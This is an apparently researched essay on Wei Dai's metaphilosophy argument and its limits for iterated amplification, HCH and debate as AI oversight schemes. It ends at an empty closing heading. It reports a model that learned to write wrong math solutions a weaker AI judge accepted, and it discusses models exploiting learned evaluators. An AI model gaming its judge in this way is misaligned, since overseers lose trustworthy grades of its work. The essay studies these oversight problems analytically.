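# Wei Dai's "Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy" and the limits of amplification schemes

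## What are amplification and debate, and why would they need good philosophy?

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposed ways of training AI systems to answer questions that no person can answer, or even check, alone. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. Both methods start from human judgement and try to build something more capable from it. In his February 2019 essay "Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy", Wei Dai argued that nobody understands what good philosophical reasoning is, and that an AI or a civilisation guided by wrong philosophy could waste most of the future's potential. If he is right, amplification and debate have a problem, because they inherit any flaws in human judgement about philosophy.

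Dai is a computer engineer who became known for his work in cryptography and has long written about AI safety and decision theory, according to *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), Forethought's podcast interview with him. Paul Christiano is the lead author of the amplification paper and a co-author of the debate paper. He is a computer scientist who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to *Paul Christiano*, his profile on the site of METR, an AI evaluation organisation he used to advise.

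Amplification and debate both address the same problem. Training an AI on a task requires some way to judge how well it is doing. The rules of Go determine who won a game, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can reliably grade an economic policy or a city's transit plan just by reading it, and waiting ten years to see the results is too slow. Developers then tend to use a proxy, such as reported user satisfaction, but an AI trained hard on that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

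### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a person (H) and the AI in training (X) work together to supply the missing grade.

1. H takes a question. Rather than answer it cold, H thinks of a sub-question that would help, and a copy of X answers that. H does this several times, then writes an answer to the original question in the light of what came back.
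2. X trains on the question and the team's final answer, so that it learns to produce in one go what the team produced together.
3. The improved X takes the old one's place as H's assistant, and the cycle starts again.

At first X answers at random and can't help H, so it can learn only the easy answers that H gives unaided. H can then use those as parts of slightly harder answers, which X learns too. The team stays a little more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning to match it. Since H's time is expensive, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. This model stands in for H when they generate X's training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the process more compactly: Amp(M) is a human who answers questions with access to a model M, and M is repeatedly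 trained to imitate Amp(M).

The 2018 paper works through the example of deciding which of two designs for a public transit system is better. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost breaks up into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. The trade-off breaks up again into what interest the city would pay on its debt, what the money would earn elsewhere, and how much we care, for its own sake, about having benefits sooner rather than later. H can get the interest rate from an economist, but philosophers disagree about whether a benefit should count for less merely because it comes later, so H has to do philosophy to compare the two designs.

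Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that amplification has no external measure of a good answer, so nothing outside the team corrects H at that point. The standard lies in how H chooses to combine the sub-answers, including any value judgements H makes, and they hope that X will learn this standard along with the skill.

Their experiments did not test whether it would. They used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program played the part of H. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. This is good evidence that the training loop is stable. They left the question of whether people can usefully split up messy real problems to later work.

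### HCH

If the cycle ran forever, with perfect imitation at each turn, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In his definition, which Pace gives in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end.

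If HCH is given the transit question, the Hugh at the top asks about cost, a Hugh below him asks about distant costs, and a third gets the question about time and can call on as many further Hughs as he likes. If each Hugh asks three sub-questions, there are 59,049 Hughs at the tenth level down. No one could build this. HCH is a standard for measuring a trained system, which will fall short of it wherever the imitation is imperfect. Christiano offered it as the best precise account he had of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems. He hoped that real systems would stay true to that judgement, provided the human is prudent and wise enough. Extra copies give Hugh more time and attention, but it is much less obvious that they give him better standards, since every copy applies the ones he started with.

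### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AIs, with a human as judge. Both AIs see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the human decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each AI trains to win. After training, the AI can answer questions without a debate.

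"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one path down it, as each side targets the other's weakest claim. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

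Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. "AI safety via debate" presents this as an empirical claim and reports a small test of it. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel per turn to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the six pixels, it sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time, provided the liar had to commit to a specific wrong digit in advance.

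### The polynomial hierarchy

Irving and colleagues explain why more rounds of argument would help with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, a fast program J replaces the human judge. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. The symbol ∃x means "there is some x", and ∀y means "for every y".

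| Statements by the debaters | What has to hold for a "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | J(q): the judge can work it out alone | P |
| One | ∃x J(q, x): some proof x passes the judge's check | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y J(q, x, y): some claim x survives every reply y | Σ₂P |
| n | n alternating claims and replies | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with q | As above, with no fixed limit | PSPACE |

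In a debate with only one statement, the judge checks a single proof. Each further round of reply lets debate settle problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question through debate. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice says 26. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 above. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second, and she must split that. After about seven halvings they are arguing over a single number. The judge, who until then has only done addition, checks whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds one more round.

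Amplification reaches the same class, PSPACE, through a tree of sub-questions of polynomial depth. A theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), reports that for problems in (a slight extension of) PSPACE, the number of places in the debate transcript that the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

The theorem assumes that J exists, however. It applies to problems where some fast procedure correctly judges the last statement, as one does for primes. Irving and colleagues call all of this an analogy, and they raise a worry about the human case that is similar to Dai's. Sophisticated reasoning may depend on methods that people do not yet understand, and a debater who wants to use such a method must first convince the judge that it is sound, "which might prove to be impossible". They also grant that a reader could believe debate works for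 telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would talk anyone out of a mistaken moral sentiment.

### Where the two schemes stand in 2026

Neither amplification nor debate has become the standard way to train an AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe current oversight as relying on human judgement, which enters training through methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn high ratings) and constitutional AI (a model critiques outputs against written principles). They list debate and iterated amplification among the proposed ways to extend it. They also tested a method loosely related to amplification, in which the AI splits up a task and a person reviews or fills in the pieces. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%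 on the questions that the AI got wrong by itself, where a human overseer is most needed.

Debate is further along. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to attack its own solutions before a weaker AI judge. When the model trained without an attacker, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when there was an attacker, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. The attacker had a word limit because in earlier runs it had won nearly every debate by writing at length. The researchers could measure these results because mathematics has an answer key, but no such key exists for value judgements, which they name among the tasks where such methods are most needed.

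In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate on an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single advocate did not help. Weaker AI models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. This study also used factual questions.

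### Metaphilosophy and Dai's five routes

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is, how people do it and how it should be done. Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about philosophical questions, which are, very roughly, those that nobody has a settled method for answering. A competent philosopher may be unable to write down the procedure she follows, just as most people speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. Someone could also, in principle, discover the right procedure but be too slow to carry it out. An engineer who wants to program philosophical reasoning into a machine directly needs a theory of it, while one who hopes the machine will learn it from people may need only competent people.

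Dai gives his motive most plainly in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a post from the same month as his essay. A good long-term future, he writes, appears to require right answers to a lot of philosophical questions that are hard for us. He could think of three ways to get them, and other people later suggested two more:

1. People solve the important problems ahead of time and program the solutions into the AI.
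2. People solve metaphilosophy, coming to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in, so that the AI can solve the problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to solve the problems.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI but before space colonisation, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years on a "long reflection".
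5. AIs are corrigible, which is to say that they help people stay in control of them and correct them. Some users care about philosophy, and their AIs keep them safe and get them a fair share of the universe until they have worked out the answers. Enough users are like this, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

Dai's list mentions neither amplification nor debate, but both fit under routes it does include. HCH is a simulation of a human, and an AI trained by amplification would learn to reason from the person at the top of the team, so both belong under learning philosophy from humans. Amplification or debate might also produce the corrigible assistants described in the last route. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that this route was the most promising of the five.

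Dai argues that each route has to overcome several obstacles at once, rather than refuting the routes one by one. The obstacles are competition between AI developers, the difficulty of getting everyone to coordinate, and what he calls human safety problems. These are flaws in people that resemble the flaws of AI systems, such as bad judgement in unfamiliar situations and openness to manipulation. A long reflection needs coordination on a scale that nobody has managed before. Corrigible AIs do what their users want, so if someone corrupts a user's values, the AI will act on the corrupted values.

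One commenter objected that "only N ways" arguments usually show a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had only listed the ways people had thought of so far, and that when every plausible approach to a problem looks hard, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. This seems fair, though the evidence is weak when so few people have tried. Another commenter asked how much philosophy a merely pretty good future would need, which is harder to answer. Dai conceded "a significant chance" that we get lucky and need rather little, but said that anyone trying to minimise existential risk should not count on it. The commenter accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because a great deal of value may depend on it, but not as proof that things will go badly without major progress. The post supports the first conclusion much better than the second.

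## What does "Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy" argue?

Dai published *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a short post, on 10 February 2019 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. Most of it is seven overlapping descriptions of philosophy, and the rest is about what to do until somebody solves metaphilosophy. When Dai later asked an optimist to explain their view, he cited this post and one other to explain his own pessimism.

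### Confusing questions and unfamiliar inputs

Dai started from the idea that philosophy is how people approach questions that are confusing or have no established method. A commenter had suggested much the same in 2010 under Dai's earlier post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, adding that a question stops being philosophy once it stops being confusing. Physics, for example, used to be called "natural philosophy". When someone asked which fields had split off from philosophy more recently, others offered psychology, mathematical logic and decision theory. On this definition, philosophy will always look less productive than it is, because the questions it resolves are no longer counted as philosophy.

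Dai explains why some questions confuse us using the machine learning idea of distributional shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the inputs it later receives. A model trained only on photographs of cats and dogs may confidently label a fox as one or the other. People can sometimes notice that an input is unfamiliar and feel confused instead of answering out of habit. Dai's examples are ethical. One is whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. Another is whether insects, or algorithms that learn from rewards, deserve moral concern. Everyday moral experience gives little guidance on these questions, but Dai thinks philosophical reasoning might let people extend their judgements to them in a principled way.

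One commenter thought that ordinary Bayesian reasoning could explain the feeling of confusion. A Bayesian agent spreads its confidence over a range of hypotheses and adjusts it as evidence comes in. If a coin lands heads 1,000 times, the agent becomes nearly certain that it always will. Then it lands tails. The agent's beliefs spread out again, and it has reason to explore before it bets. (If it began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, that one tail widens the spread of its estimate by about 40%.)

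This is a decent account of how an agent might notice that something is wrong. It explains less about what the agent should do next, because the agent can only shift confidence among hypotheses it already has. In "Metaphilosophical Mysteries", Dai had pointed out that an agent built to reason from a fixed prior, or starting set of probabilities, could never discover that the prior was wrong. But he thought people had recently made that discovery about the "universal prior", which is defined in terms of everything a Turing machine can compute.

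### A slow method that may be fully general

Dai suggests that philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem, though his only support is that we don't seem to have a reason to think otherwise. But philosophy is slow: a person who spends a lifetime on a philosophical problem will often have little chance of reaching justified confidence, and humanity has worked on some problems for thousands of years without a final answer. So unfamiliar situations are still dangerous for people, even if they have a general way of dealing with them.

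Because philosophy is slow, it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. Dai says this has happened historically: philosophers worked on scientific method instead of trying to settle each question about nature, and on decision theory instead of analyzing each decision separately. Metaphilosophy would similarly use philosophy to find faster ways of doing philosophy.

A commenter objected that philosophy doesn't solve problems, but asks good questions and breaks off pieces small enough for some science to work on. Another replied that philosophers propose answers all the time and mostly fail to convince each other. Agreement would prove little anyway, since by this commenter's count philosophers accepted for 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. The first commenter's objection weakens Dai's claim that philosophy is fully general.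 It matters less to his worry about AI, because an AI that divided up moral questions badly could do as much harm as one that answered them badly.

Dai infers from philosophy's generality that it is also complex. If philosophy can solve every problem in some very large class, its computational complexity must be as high as that of any problem in the class. He uses the term loosely, and the measure could be computer time, a level of the polynomial hierarchy, the years a particular group of people would need, or the number of rounds of AI debate.

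This inference also drew the objection that philosophy's job is to work out how to solve problems, not to solve the hardest ones. Trying every route and keeping the shortest is a correct method for planning a tour of 60 cities, and it takes one line to state, but no computer could ever finish running it. So finding a method can be much easier than using it, and Dai himself had just said that philosophy is best used to find methods. His inference holds only for questions that no method can answer faster than philosophy itself, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

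### Debate with no last round

Dai says that philosophy looks to an observer like an endless game of debate, in which people put forward ideas, arguments, counterarguments and counter-counterarguments while also trying to judge the answers proposed so far. He later named two works that he thought had influenced him, "AI safety via debate" and "Four Layers of Intellectual Conversation", a 2016 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer who founded LessWrong. Both stress how much a large number of rounds can achieve. Dai therefore took one of his measures of philosophical difficulty from debate, a scheme that his argument challenges.

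In mathematics, a proof settles the dispute, perhaps after a couple more rounds in which people find and repair flaws. Wei Dai therefore compares mathematics to NP, the class of problems in which a judge checks one statement. He suggests that philosophy may have no fixed number of rounds of debate that would settle every problem.

That claim doesn't by itself show that debate would fail, because no fixed number of rounds is enough for counting primes either, and debate still works there. Debate would fail if the number of rounds grew too fast for anyone to complete them, or if nobody could tell when to stop.

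Another comment under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as "weakly verifiable argumentation". Mathematicians can break a proof into small steps from agreed axioms, and each step takes a short, fixed time to check. Philosophers have no agreed list of permitted steps. Any step might be refuted by an argument that nobody has thought of yet, and that argument might be refuted by another. Philosophers can make progress if they are good at predicting which arguments will hold up, but they never know for certain. Some philosophical problems become mathematics when people find axioms and a precise statement for them, and others become science when people find a check they trust, such as repeating an experiment. The commenter left open whether all of philosophy might eventually become mathematics or science.

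The theorems about debate assume a reliable judge of the last statement. If philosophical arguments are only weakly verifiable, there may be no such judge, which is a more serious problem for debate than the number of rounds.

### A machine that can change its answer

Finally, Dai compares philosophy to the General Turing machine, a model of computation from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gives its answer and stops. A General Turing machine can edit its answer and never has to stop. It solves a problem if it makes only a finite number of edits and its final answer is correct.

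A General Turing machine is more powerful than an ordinary one because it can edit its output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary machine can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever halt. To solve this problem, a General Turing machine first prints "never halts", then simulates the program and changes its answer to "halts" if the simulation stops. It makes at most one edit, and its final answer is always right.

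Suppose we give the machine two programs. One searches for four positive whole numbers whose fifth powers add up to another fifth power, and halts if it finds them. The other does the same for two positive cubes that add up to a cube. The machine initially prints "never halts" for both. That answer is correct for the cubes, because no such cubes exist, but the machine will change its answer about the fifth powers when the simulated search reaches 144, because 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Until then, the two outputs are identical, so a reader can't tell whether either answer is final. Waiting longer would never confirm the answer about the cubes, so the reader needs a proof from somewhere else to be sure of it.

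Dai thinks philosophy is much like this. People keep changing their minds as new arguments come in, and they never know when they have reached the right answer. The history of probability he gave in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* is an example. People started with no concept of probability and moved on to gambles and expected value, then to Bayesian updating, expected utility maximisation and the universal prior, and then came to suspect that these too were wrong or incomplete. Anyone who had stopped at an earlier stage would have had a plausible theory and no sign that it would be revised.

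But the analogy assumes that philosophy eventually settles on the truth, and Dai gives no argument for this. Someone watching the machine could not tell whether it would edit forever, stop at a false answer, or stop at the truth. In 2010, Dai himself thought that objective truth in ethics either doesn't exist or is much harder to find than in decision theory. The commenters on that post also discussed the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who works on Ockham's razor. On their account of his view, an inductive reasoner has to change their mind several times before reaching the truth, and should do so as seldom as possible. Even a reasoner who followed that advice would not know which change of mind was the last.

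### Protecting the process or copying it

Dai says that if a General Turing machine were your only way to solve some very important problems, you would try to find out how it worked and make many copies. If you couldn't, you would put "layers and layers of protection around it". For human philosophy, protection might mean a global agreement to stop technological progress, or one group gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power over everyone else to impose a stop. Another protection might be for AIs to take their ultimate goals from simulated humans in a safe virtual environment. This last idea resembles HCH, which a commenter brought up, but Dai's post mentions neither HCH nor amplification.

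The alternative is to train a machine learning system on what people visibly do when they philosophise, including any intermediate steps they record. Dai sees two problems with this. First, much of the process may happen inside people's heads, where training data can't record it. Second, without a theory of the process, nobody can check that the copy would eventually reach the same answers. For instance, a copy of the machine in the example above could print "never halts" for both programs and match the original for as long as anyone watched, but lack the instruction that changes the answer.

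### The three-part model

Dai then divides philosophical reasoning into three activities, to show more concretely why it is hard for machine learning to capture:

- **A.** Propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments. Some will come to mind more readily than others, so people draw them from an implicit probability distribution.
- **B.** Evaluate the ideas and arguments that people have already proposed.
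- **C.** Update a hidden state in the light of past arguments. This changes how one does A and B from then on.

Gettier's counterexamples can illustrate all three. Thinking of them was A, and seeing that they defeated the old definition of knowledge was B. Philosophers who learned from them then became quicker to look for strange cases themselves and harder to satisfy with a neat definition, and that change was C.

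Part B looks the easiest to learn, because there is plenty of evidence about which arguments people find convincing. So a developer might train a model to do B and use a standard optimisation algorithm to search for the arguments it scores highest. Dai grants that this could work out well, perhaps with precautions against adversarial examples (inputs that exploit a flaw in a learned model). But he argues that without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy, nobody can be confident that leaving out A and C won't lead to disaster, especially in the long run.

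He doesn't say how the disaster would happen, but his earlier point about unfamiliar inputs suggests one way. The model learns to evaluate the kinds of arguments people propose, but the search goes far beyond those. Suppose the model wrongly gives top marks to one bad argument in every 10,000. Someone who thinks of 100 arguments will probably never encounter such a mistake, but a search through ten million will find about a thousand and select them because they score so well. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained without an attacker exploited its judge in much the same way. Leaving out C causes a different problem, because the standards of evaluation stay as they were when training ended. A model that had learned B from philosophers before Gettier might have kept giving high marks to the old definition of knowledge.

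Dai thought that learning the other two parts looked very hard or impossible, because there is too little training data for A and nobody can observe the hidden state that C updates. The second reason is less conclusive. A learner can sometimes infer a hidden state from its effects, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever, and Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* holds that AI can plausibly mimic whatever lets people know such things. Even then, Dai's problem of checking the result would remain.

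### Could agreement between models replace a theory?

One commenter did not see how anyone could ever know that they had solved metaphilosophy. The commenter proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and testing these against each other and against human reasoning kept out of the training data. The models could give different answers, as long as each rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could take some action that most of the models rated as good. The commenter was optimistic that this would work fairly early on, but called the optimism "not well justified and possibly motivated".

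Dai replied in the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that this could work but was much riskier than either gaining a real understanding of philosophy or protecting a group of people who could reason without time pressure. The models might all fail on a whole class of philosophical problems, and nobody would test for it because nobody would have realised that the class existed. This is a strong reply, because testing models on held-back human reasoning catches a model that has learned badly from people but can't catch a gap in what people have thought about so far. Agreement between the models adds little assurance if they all learned from the same human writing.

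Dai was less convincing on how anyone would know that they had succeeded. He said success would mean understanding philosophy as well as we understand mathematics or science, which describes the goal without giving a test for it. He added that our understanding of science has problems of its own. His protected group would be the best AI researchers and philosophers, working in a safe environment with well-chosen rules for social interaction and free to hand questions on to other reasoning processes. They might overlook the same class of problems as the models, but they would have as long as they needed to discover it.

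### Does metaphilosophy have to wait?

Several commenters doubted that moving from philosophy to metaphilosophy makes the problem any easier. One compared it to a person who can't understand mathematics and decides to work on metamathematics instead. The same commenter described a circular problem in which you build a very capable AI to find out what conscious experience is, but to control the AI you must specify human values, which requires saying something about conscious experience.

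Another commenter developed this doubt, arguing that you would seem to need to know a lot about a hard philosophical problem, or about similar problems, before you could believe that a certain computation would solve it. Automating a skill also tends to be harder than having it, just as programming a robot to walk is harder than walking. In this commenter's most hopeful story, a community of philosophers makes a lot of progress on particular problems, in decision theory or epistemology for example, and notices that a few techniques produce many of the solutions. The philosophers then find reasons to expect those techniques to work on new problems, which would make the techniques the solution to metaphilosophy.

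Dai said that their positions were close, but he gave more weight to other routes. He argued that a general class of problems may be easier to understand than one of its members. For example, someone who programs an AI with a good decision theory can have it solve a complex decision problem that they barely understand. He added that people can already do philosophy, though very slowly, just as they can already walk. He is right that the comparison with walking does little to show that particular problems must come first, since lack of practice at walking was not what held roboticists back. His decision theory example supports him less well, because by his own 2010 account the theory grew out of the study of particular gambles, which is roughly the order the commenter expected.

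In the same discussion, Dai said he had never meant to suggest that he expected anyone to solve metaphilosophy before somebody builds an AGI, an AI with general abilities at the human level or above. He thought working on it had a small chance of producing a large benefit. He also thought someone had to attempt the problem, if only to produce evidence that it is hard. Without that evidence, he did not know how to persuade people to accept social measures that require sacrifice, such as stopping technological progress, though he did not expect the evidence to be very persuasive.

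## Does the argument show that amplification fails, and what did Christiano reply?

Dai's argument doesn't show that amplification would fail at Christiano's goal of intent alignment, which means producing an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. It does give some reason to think that people could build such an AI and still lose much of the future's value. Christiano accepted that this could happen, but he and Dai disagreed about how likely it was and whether it is part of the problem amplification is meant to solve.

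*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* mentions debate but not amplification, so a reader has to assemble the case against amplification from Dai's other writing. Christiano made his main replies in discussions in 2018, before the essay appeared, so they address the worries behind it rather than its text.

### The case in steps

1. Several approaches to AI alignment will mainly speed up the kinds of intellectual progress that resemble problems low in the polynomial hierarchy, which a judge can settle after a few rounds of claim and reply. Dai wrote this in December 2018 in "Three AI Safety Related Ideas", a post that *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* cites for background. He did not say which approaches he meant.
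2. Philosophical progress may resemble problems high in the hierarchy or outside it, or people may simply not know how to express it as a problem low down. This comes from the same post. The 2019 essay adds the suggestion that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical question.
3. Technology would therefore speed up more than philosophy does. Dai was comparing this with a world without AI, and he granted that it might still be better than a world with only unaligned AI.
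4. New technology puts people in unfamiliar situations, and philosophy, their general way of handling these, is slow. The 2019 essay supplies the slowness. Dai spelled out the worry about AI-driven change in a comment in May 2025.
5. Amplification may also rely on people who each see only a small piece of a problem, and nobody knows whether such people can together carry out every kind of reasoning. Dai said this to Christiano in 2018, and it is the only step aimed at amplification by name.

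Step 3 would matter because philosophy could speed up and still fall further behind technology. If AI made engineers a hundred times faster and philosophers ten times faster, one year would bring a century's worth of new technology but only a decade's worth of philosophy, putting philosophers another 90 years behind.

Nobody knows whether the numbers would look like that. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* in February 2019, Shah pointed out that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so the question is whether AI would widen the gap faster than it would have widened anyway. He guessed that AI might even narrow it, because people are only just capable of philosophy, while other animals manage a little technology and no philosophy, so philosophy may have more room to improve. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong, though Dai's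 step 3 also rests on intuition.

### Does the polynomial hierarchy apply to philosophy?

The hierarchy sorts problems by how the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Counting the primes below n has an obvious input size. Philosophers usually ask a single question with no input size, such as whether it is wrong to create a person whose life will be short but happy. For any single yes-or-no question with a right answer, some trivial program prints that answer, though we may not know which program it is. The claim that philosophy sits high in the hierarchy is therefore neither true nor false until somebody specifies a family of questions and how to measure their size. However, Dai said only that the two were "analogous".

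The analogy is also weaker than it seems, because debate and amplification both reach PSPACE, which contains the entire polynomial hierarchy, if given enough rounds or sub-questions. A problem could therefore lie outside the hierarchy, as Dai feared philosophy might, and still be within reach of both schemes in theory.

In practice, rounds cost money and judges get tired. If a developer can afford to train on debates of six turns, the resulting AI will help first with questions that can be settled in six turns. That is a reasonable version of step 1 that doesn't depend on complexity theory. The most robust part of step 2 is Dai's last alternative, that people may not know how to turn philosophical progress into a problem where someone can reliably check the final statement.

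Step 5 raises a separate difficulty. Giving each person only a small input has a safety benefit, because a few lines of text offer less room to confuse or manipulate the reader. But a philosopher's view of an argument may depend on years of reading that a short message can't convey, so splitting the argument into pieces might lose what made her judgement good. Dai claimed only that nobody had shown this doesn't happen. That is a fair objection to relying on the method, but it isn't evidence that the method fails.

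### Are philosophical errors failures of alignment?

In 2018, Christiano listed seven ways in which a well-meaning AI might go wrong and asked whether they counted as alignment failures. In four of them the AI does something it shouldn't:

- It makes a binding deal with a competitor under pressure, and its user would eventually recognise the deal as a bad one.
- It doesn't understand consciousness, and takes the risk of running simulations that turn out to contain terrible suffering.
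- It accepts a risk of extinction, in fighting for its user's values, that the user would on reflection find unacceptable.
- It gives in to someone who threatens to blow up the world, when it should have refused.

In the other three, the AI fails to do something it should. In one, it misses a chance, available only before it becomes too powerful, for acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can reason about each other). In another, it cautiously avoids a compromise with a competitor and loses out. In the third, it overlooks a surprising argument for developing as fast as possible and wastes half the value of the universe.

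Christiano did not count any of these as alignment problems. In the binding deal, the AI is trying to do right by its user and gets a hard question wrong. People would face the same question without AI, and the techniques for answering it are probably unrelated to those for building an AI that won't kill us. An AI may well end up solving many of these problems, but he thought that didn't make them alignment problems, just as it wouldn't make a theorem in complexity theory one. He conceded that if an AI took control of the world from people and then never resolved such questions, that would probably be an alignment failure.

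Alex Zhu, a participant in the discussion, had classed all seven as alignment failures. He expected that an AI trying to do the right thing would make some mistake of this kind by default, and compared it to a well-intentioned assistant whose mind works very differently from yours. He argued that even a corrigible AI of this kind would be catastrophic unless it was good enough at figuring out what is right. To be safe, it would at least have to know when to consult its user first.

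Christiano replied that knowing when to ask is much easier than knowing the answer. You might need incredible sophistication to work out which binding deals are good, but very little to notice that a deal restricting everything you do from now on is important. He thought simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources would also cover the rest of the list, except perhaps acausal trade. He suspected that Zhu was imagining an AI that was "really smart in some ways and implausibly dumb in others", worse than existing machine learning systems at predicting what a person would consider potentially catastrophic.

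This is a strong reply for the four cases in which the AI acts. It works less well for the other three, because there is no drastic act to flag. When the AI avoids a compromise and loses out, caution causes the loss. When it develops too slowly, each day looks like a harmless continuation of the last. Even with the binding deal, asking first only passes the question to the user, who may face the same deadline and know no more philosophy. Caution protects people from a sudden disaster, but they still have to find the right answer eventually.

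Dai questioned whether the uneven AI was so implausible. Even if people working on small inputs can in principle do every kind of reasoning, they may need many more rounds of amplification to become good at some kinds than at others. At any given stage, the AI could be far better than people at designing chips but worse at spotting a moral trap. He added that Christiano's scheme depends on both this divided human reasoning and machine learning, so if either were weak at some kind of reasoning, the AI would be too.

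So amplification could achieve everything Christiano meant by intent alignment, and all seven cases could still occur. Excluding them from the definition of alignment makes the technical problem clearer but doesn't make them less likely, and Christiano didn't say that it did.

### Overseers and users

Shah, commenting under "Three AI Safety Related Ideas", hoped to deal with human safety problems by training the people who supervise AIs not to have them. Christiano replied that people play two roles in amplification, overseer and user. Overseers train the AI to reason corrigibly, because nobody understands such reasoning well enough to program it directly. The finished AI then helps users get what they "really" want. He usually pictured the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to the company's website.

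Developers have to solve the overseers' safety problems to achieve intent alignment at all. They can choose and train overseers, though Christiano thought most human flaws would remain, so they must also use overseers in ways that tolerate those flaws. They can't do the same for users. Nobody can replace the public with trained supervisors, since the AI exists to serve the public. For users, he suggested other measures:

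- Learn more about how to deliberate well and about which pressures corrupt people's values.
- Build AIs that are better at helping people to clarify what they want, relative to how good they are at manipulation.
- Change institutions and default settings. The designers of a potentially manipulative technology could make a large difference to how values evolve just by choosing its defaults.
- Give very wise people more influence, whether they gain it through resources or through other people's trust.

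In the long run, Christiano expected AI systems to do far more of this work than people would. But he also said a lot of damage could happen first, which is close to Dai's worry.

Dai called the distinction "really important" but questioned whether it held up. Christiano's earlier writing on corrigibility mentioned only one human, the overseer, and argued that a roughly corrigible AI would improve itself because it would know that she wanted a better approximation of her preferences. Dai asked whether that argument still works if the AI serves somebody else. Christiano explained that the overseer trains the system to answer questions such as what the agent should do to be corrigible to Alice, the customer it serves. Dai pointed out that the company's AI won't tell Alice how to hack into a bank, and won't let her modify it or shut it down. He thought "helpful to the extent allowed by Google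 policies" would describe it better. Christiano had already accepted that the agent would be imperfectly corrigible, because the engineers' motives are imperfect.

The two roles also overlap on philosophical questions. Suppose Alice is unsure whether to have children, and the AI gives her an argument that changes her mind. The overseer has to decide whether to reward this as help or punish it as manipulation. To decide well, the overseer needs some view of how a good argument differs from one that merely persuades, and Dai thought people would need metaphilosophy to teach an AI this distinction. Training the overseer doesn't remove the difficulty unless somebody knows what to teach her.

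Christiano returned to the users' side of the problem in a 2021 post called "Decoupling deliberation from competition". He proposed separating the process by which people work out what they want from the struggle for money and power, so that nobody has to cut their thinking short to keep up. This would help with the binding deal, which the AI signed only because a competitor was pressing. It would help less with someone who has enough time but reasons badly.

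### Could a corrigible AI help to solve metaphilosophy?

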